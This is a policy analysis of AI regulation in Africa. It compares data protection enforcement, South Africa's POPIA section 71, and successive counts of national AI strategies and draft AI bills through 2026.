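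However, all three interventions concerned biometric data. An authority can more easily stop a company from collecting face or iris scans than stop a lender from using lawfully held customer records to wrongly refuse people credit. Kenya has made some progress on the lending problem. The Future of Privacy Forum reports numerous Kenyan enforcement decisions arising from digital lending, some of them against repeat offenders. These decisions show that Kenya's authority is willing to act on credit scoring, though the repeat offenders suggest that its penalties have not always worked.

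A lack of money also limits data protection authorities. Tsebee and Oloyede, despite their optimism, describe authorities that lack the budgets or technical staff to investigate complex AI systems. Mauritius's authority complained that a funding cut had stopped it from hiring competent people, and someone sued Nigeria's government for failing to fund the country's authority.

Some governments are now adding AI rules to their data protection laws, which Future of Privacy Forum analysts call a "backdoor" way to regulate AI, according to TechCabal's *Why African countries are using data protection laws as backdoor* (2026). Angola's data protection agency proposed the most detailed version in March 2025. Its draft covers "automated or semi-automated" decisions, which would make it harder for a bank to avoid the rules by involving an employee in the decision. Lenders would have to tell people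 when a credit report led to a refusal and explain the algorithm and criteria. People could also challenge an AI system's decisions and demand that a human take part. But the draft has exceptions for contracts and explicit consent, and a borrower who needs the money may not feel free to withhold consent.

Ghana's 2025 bill would require automated decisions to be explainable, open to challenge and subject to human oversight. The country's 2012 Act required only that people be notified, which is more than Davis and Trott found in POPIA. Both reforms were proposals when the Future of Privacy Forum described them. If legislators adopt them, they will accept much of the criticism of existing data protection law but keep data protection law as the main way to regulate AI.

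### South Africa since 2024

The Information Regulator could settle some of the doubts about section 71 by issuing guidance, without waiting for parliament. Davis and Trott reported that it had issued none, and it appears to have issued none by December 2026. It has issued guidance on other subjects, including elections and unsolicited sales messages (Information Regulator, *Guidance note on direct marketing*, 2024). The law firm Werksmans (2026) expected it to issue guidance next on sending data abroad, along with a code of conduct for places with gated access.

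Msibi's *Artificial Intelligence Accountability and Data Protection in South Africa* (June 2026) likewise described the guidance on automated decisions as limited and found no high-profile enforcement against AI systems. It is weak support because it relies partly on Davis and Trott and lists explicit consent among section 71's exceptions, while Novazi's account of the section does not.

The regulator's plan for the year to March 2027 gives little sign that section 71 is a priority. Its list of subjects on which the regulator lacks a clear policy position includes security cameras and the sale of personal information, but not automated decisions. Its POPIA enforcement targets concern complaints, and the regulator aims to complete 50% of complex ones on time, down from the 66% it achieved in 2024/25. That year it had a budget of R110.8 million, and companies kept hiring away the privacy specialists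 it had trained. The plan does commit the regulator to sending proposed POPIA amendments to the justice minister by March 2027, and the regulator's chairperson, Pansy Tlakula, wants them to address AI.

The regulator has become tougher in other areas. It recently fined First National Bank R1 million after an incident that compromised clients' data, as Tredger (2026) reported in *SA’s data legislation advancing but gaps remain as AI is entrenched*. The fine does not show how the regulator would respond if the bank's software wrongly refused a customer.

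According to Juta's *POPIA and AI* (2026), Tlakula argues that POPIA should remain the legal foundation of AI regulation, with AI-specific rules added to it. But she has called the current position "a free for all" because South Africa has no national AI policy. According to Mzekandaba's *InfoReg unpacks regulatory complexities posed by AI* (2026), one of her senior colleagues, Tshepo Boikanyo, said that AI models often keep personal information beyond its intended purpose, contrary to POPIA, and that the regulator does not know what then happens to it.

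Snail ka Mtuze, who helped set up the Information Regulator, proposes that a separate institute oversee AI and work with the regulator on data questions. He wants the president to create the institute by proclamation now and leave legislation for later. A new body could deal with harms that POPIA does not cover because they have little to do with personal data. But it would need the same scarce specialists that the regulator is already struggling to keep.

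## Who has used the mapping, and what has changed by December 2026

The most visible users of the mapping have been the people who made it. Power Singh Inc. announced it in 2022, and Davis and Trott, who both worked on it, relied on it in 2024 when they wrote that "disturbingly few measures" govern AI in Africa. This reuse shows that the firm stood by its findings, but not that anyone else found them useful.

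Davis and Trott also cited Data Protection Africa for the number of countries with data protection laws. ALT Advisory runs that database separately from the mapping, so a writer who cites the database may not have read the mapping. In 2026 the OECD published a case study also called *AI governance in Africa*, so a search for citations by title will find both the case study and the mapping.

ICTworks, a website about technology in international development, hosts a copy of the report and has republished part of its text. It does not seem to have checked the report, because the republished passage repeats a mistaken reference to the OECD's "60-country membership". The OECD had 38 members in 2022, and 60 was the number of countries whose AI policies it tracked.

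### Where the number 38 comes from

The clearest independent citation of the mapping is in Okolo and Raji's *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (2026). They wrote that about 38 of 55 African countries have data protection laws with provisions on data "processed through automated means", citing the mapping and two other works. But the mapping lists 30 countries with a Yes on automated decisions, so the 38 can't have come from it.

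The other two works both give 38, but they count countries with data protection rules, whether or not those rules deal with automated decisions. Okolo (2024), in *Operationalizing Comprehensive Data Governance in Africa*, counted 38 AU member states with data protection regulations. Raji, Wilder and colleagues (2025), in *An assessment of the enforcement mechanisms in African data protection laws*, counted 38 countries that had enacted a data protection law by 31 March 2024 and 17 that had not.

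Davis and Trott also give a figure of 38, taken from Data Protection Africa in March 2023, but theirs includes draft laws. Okolo and Raji do not cite the mapping.

ALT Advisory asked about rights over automated *decisions*, so its mapping is the wrong source for the sentence if automated processing means any handling of personal data by computer. All 38 laws may regulate processing in that loose sense, because data protection laws generally cover personal data held on computers. But a law can require a bank to keep its customer database secure without giving a refused borrower any way to object to the software's decision.

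Okolo and Raji share ALT Advisory's view that data protection law is not enough to regulate AI. They took their count of national strategies from Okolo's own later work, which is understandable, since the mapping's figures were three years old by then.

### The African Union's 2024 strategy

The African Union's *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2024) was the official document most likely to use a continental mapping, since it has an annex on national AI strategies. ALT Advisory's name does not appear in the strategy's text or footnotes, and the acknowledgements list none of the mapping's four researchers. The drafters instead cited UNESCO's survey, and they thank one of its two authors, Prateek Sibal, as a contributor.

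Some passages in the two documents are almost the same, including the description of what the AU's working group on AI was to study. Both follow the 2019 Sharm El Sheikh Declaration, so the similarity isn't evidence that one borrowed from the other.

The AU's Executive Council adopted the strategy in Accra in July 2024. The working group from 2019 helped guide the drafting. Okolo and Raji describe the strategy as non-binding guidance that could prepare the way for a binding regional instrument.

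The strategy asks member states for several of the things ALT Advisory had counted: a national AI strategy, a council or similar body, and a place for AI in the national development plan. It recommends that countries start with the laws they already have, including those on consumer protection, competition, intellectual property and access to information. It says governments should enforce these laws, amend them where necessary, and then look for gaps. Its examples of possible gaps are protection for gig workers, standards for public bodies that buy AI, and approval of AI as a medical device. It also proposes public registers of the AI systems in use, with details of who may be affected and how to complain.

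The AU set aside 2025 and 2026 for governance frameworks, national strategies and fundraising. A review follows in 2027, and work on the core projects begins in 2028. The first phase therefore ends in December 2026, which makes it a fair time to check on the national strategies.

Governments have been quicker to sign joint statements than to adopt their own AI strategies. At a summit in Rwanda in April 2025, 49 of the 55 AU member states endorsed the Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence, which came with a proposal for a $60 billion fund. A year later, the OECD listed only 17 with a national AI strategy.

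### From four strategies to seventeen

That list is in the OECD's *AI governance in Africa* (2026), which draws on a March 2026 workshop in Nairobi with officials from 12 African countries. The list is the most recent detailed count found. Counts published between the mapping and the OECD report do not rise steadily.

| Count | Information as of | Total | Countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALT Advisory | June 2022 | 4 | Egypt, Mauritius, Morocco, Sierra Leone |
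| Davis and Trott | March 2023 | 7 | The same four, plus Algeria, Benin and Uganda |
| African Union | July 2024 | 6 | Algeria, Benin, Egypt, Mauritius, Rwanda, Senegal |
| Okolo and Raji | July 2025 | 13, including draft policies | Algeria, Benin, Egypt, Ethiopia, Ghana, Kenya, Lesotho, Mauritius, Nigeria, Rwanda, Senegal, Tunisia, Zambia |
| OECD | April 2026 | 17 | The same 13, plus Côte d'Ivoire, Libya, Mauritania and Zimbabwe |

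Only Egypt and Mauritius appear in all five rows.

Of the three strategies that raised the count from four to seven, only Benin's, from 2023, was clearly new. Algeria's dates from 2021, according to the African Union. Uganda's was its broad strategy on the fourth industrial revolution, which the mapping had marked Partial and Davis and Trott counted in full.

If the African Union's date is right, the mapping was wrong to list Algeria as a No, and there were at least five strategies by ALT Advisory's standard. The OECD dates Algeria's strategy to 2024. Both dates could be correct, because the African Union noted that Algeria was revising its strategy at the time.

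Morocco and Sierra Leone are a bigger problem for the mapping. Both had a Yes in 2022, but neither is in any of the last three lists. The African Union credits Morocco with an international AI research centre and a report on trusted AI, and places it among countries that had taken "significant steps" towards a policy. Governments rarely abolish a strategy, so the later compilers probably missed the two countries' documents or decided they were not really AI strategies. ALT Advisory's findings do not identify the documents, which makes it hard to tell who is right.

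Different definitions explain much of the remaining disagreement. The African Union counted only stand-alone AI strategies, so it left out Kenya, South Africa and Uganda, which it described as handling AI together with other new technologies. Okolo and Raji included draft policies, which the mapping covered under a separate question. Trackers also date Egypt's strategy to either 2020 or 2021 and Rwanda's to either 2022 or 2023, perhaps because one compiler used the approval date and another the publication date.

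The OECD's list also has errors. Zimbabwe appears twice, under 2023 and 2026, and Lesotho is listed both as having adopted a strategy and as still developing one. Without Lesotho, the total would be 16. A 2026 report by Yellow Card, a financial technology company, also gives 16, according to WeeTracker's *Africa Data Watchdogs Hand Down Fines, Prison Terms As Enforcement Ramps Up* (2026), though the match may be a coincidence.

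For Zimbabwe, 2026 looks like the better date, because Tech Hive Advisory's *Bimonthly Update on Privacy in Africa* (2026) listed it among six countries that were advancing their AI governance in January and February of that year. The change is sharper for Libya, which had a No on all six of the mapping's questions in 2022 and has a strategy that the OECD dates to 2025.

Even so, the number of countries with a strategy has grown since 2022. The OECD dates 13 countries' strategies to 2023 or later. If we leave out Algeria and Lesotho because of the doubts about them, 11 countries that had no strategy in the mapping have since adopted one.

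The OECD's dates also suggest that ALT Advisory was mostly right in its old disagreement with UNESCO. Ten countries told UNESCO in 2020 that they had launched an AI strategy, and the mapping gave all ten a No. Four of them are now on the OECD's list, all with later dates: Senegal and Ghana in 2023, Zambia in 2024, and Zimbabwe in 2023 or 2026. The other six, including Cameroon and Madagascar, are still not on it. If the ten governments had adopted strategies by 2020, the OECD would probably have found at least one dated that early. This makes ALT Advisory's suspicion that governments were keeping finished strategies out of public view look less likely.

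### Bills, but no sign of a law

The mapping's finding on dedicated AI legislation has held up better. There is still no sign that any AU member state has such a law in force, although none of the recent sources found checked all 55 states.

Several countries are closer to having AI laws than they were in 2022. In Nigeria, four consolidated AI bills passed their second reading in the House of Representatives on 3 December 2024. Okolo and Raji examined one, the Control of Usage of Artificial Intelligence Technology in Nigeria Bill. It would prohibit discrimination, hold both developers and users of AI accountable, and set penalties. It also calls for risk assessment, but does not sort AI systems into levels of risk as the European Union's law does. A company could not easily tell from the bill whether a medical diagnosis tool faces stricter duties than a film recommender.

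Kenya's Robotics and Artificial Intelligence Society Bill of 2023, which the Robotics Society of Kenya published, would create a professional society and require licences for AI and robotics. Critics called its approach narrow and said it lacked effective means of enforcement. In December 2026, a Kenyan Senate committee advised against proceeding with the country's AI Bill. Ethiopia and Morocco also have drafts.

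None of this would change the mapping's table. The first question covers only existing laws, and the question about drafts covers policies and papers that lead to a strategy. A bill before parliament fits neither, so Nigeria would get the same No for legislation as a country where nobody has proposed a law. This is a serious gap for readers who want to know where binding rules may come next.

A No for legislation is also a less clear sign than it was that a government is behind. The OECD concluded from the Nairobi workshop that countries do not need a comprehensive AI law straight away, and that strengthening existing rules and regulators is often more feasible. The African Union gives much the same advice, which a government could follow carefully and still have a No.

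But the OECD also found that regulators in most of these countries have little technical capacity to assess the risks of AI, and existing law offers little protection if they can't examine the software.

No one appears to have done a full recount of the mapping's other two indicators, expert bodies and development plans. The African Union reported that AI's place in national plans was "gaining momentum" but gave no number. Expert bodies would be awkward to count again because governments have moved on from taskforces. Rwanda, for example, has a Centre for the Fourth Industrial Revolution that supports the use of AI in government.

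### South Africa's withdrawn draft

South Africa published a draft national AI policy on 10 April 2026 and withdrew it on 26 April because it contained fictitious references. The country's entry for a draft policy in the 2022 mapping was No. In 2026 the correct entry could differ between March, mid-April and May, depending partly on whether a withdrawn draft counts.

ALT Advisory asked whether a country has a draft policy, white paper or green paper that "indicates progress towards developing an AI strategy". A Yes required clear evidence that the document exists.

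In mid-April the draft was clearly a Yes, because it was public and about AI. Its fictitious references did not affect the answer, since contents did not count.

The answer for May is harder to decide. Read literally, the rule of evidence still gives a Yes, because a withdrawn document still exists. But the question is whether the country *has* a draft policy, and a government that has withdrawn its text is no longer proposing it, so No is the better answer for that draft. Someone might prefer Partial because officials had done some work, but Partial is undefined, so a reader would not know what it meant here.

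South Africa's communications department had already published a national AI policy framework in 2024, and the OECD lists the country as having a policy under development since that year. The framework would probably have justified a Yes by itself, and it is stronger evidence than the news story behind Tunisia's Yes. Unless the government has abandoned the framework too, the correct answer was Yes in March, mid-April and May.

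A table updated every year would show no change for South Africa, although the country published a national policy and withdrew it within 16 days. The OECD's list, which is current to April 2026, also leaves this out and gives only "2024" for South Africa. A column for each document's status and date, with entries such as "open for comment" or "withdrawn", would fix much of this. It would not have revealed the false references, which someone had to find by looking them up.

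### What later trackers record

Newer trackers have started to add detail that a "Yes" in the mapping leaves out, mostly on data protection. CIPIT's *Data Governance Across Africa*, a dashboard updated in April 2026, records whether each country has a data protection law and whether its data protection authority is operating. It lists 44 countries with laws and 37 with working authorities. The distinction is useful because someone refused a loan has nowhere to complain if the authority has not opened yet.

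The dashboard still needs checking, much as the mapping did. CIPIT says the AU has 54 members, but it has 55. CIPIT also counts 44 countries with a law and seven without one, which leaves three of the 54 unaccounted for. Yellow Card's report from the same month lists 45 laws and 39 working authorities.

Raji and colleagues went further and read the laws themselves. Three researchers separately examined the enforcement provisions of 20 African data protection laws available in English. All 20 provide for a data protection authority, fines and criminal penalties. They differ more in what they offer the person harmed, with 13 letting people go to court themselves. Under the other seven, someone whose data a company has misused depends more on the authority to act. The sample leaves out laws published only in French, Portuguese or Arabic, so it provides little evidence about countries such as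 Morocco and Senegal.

A legal provision also doesn't show whether anyone has been penalised under it. WeeTracker reports that Uganda had its first criminal conviction under data protection law in July 2025, when a director of a digital lender went to prison for using personal data without consent.

There is less of this for AI policy itself. Tech Labari's 2025 scores include monitoring, and the African Union has promised an African AI readiness index and a public dashboard, with member states reporting the budgets, funding and targets of their national strategies. Budgets would be especially helpful, because the OECD found that countries often struggle to carry out their AI strategies, and money is one of the main reasons. The count of 17 strategies doesn't distinguish a strategy with no funding from one with a staffed office.

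UNESCO's survey showed a weakness in self-reporting. The African Union's dashboard would be more reliable if every entry linked to the strategy and the budget behind it.
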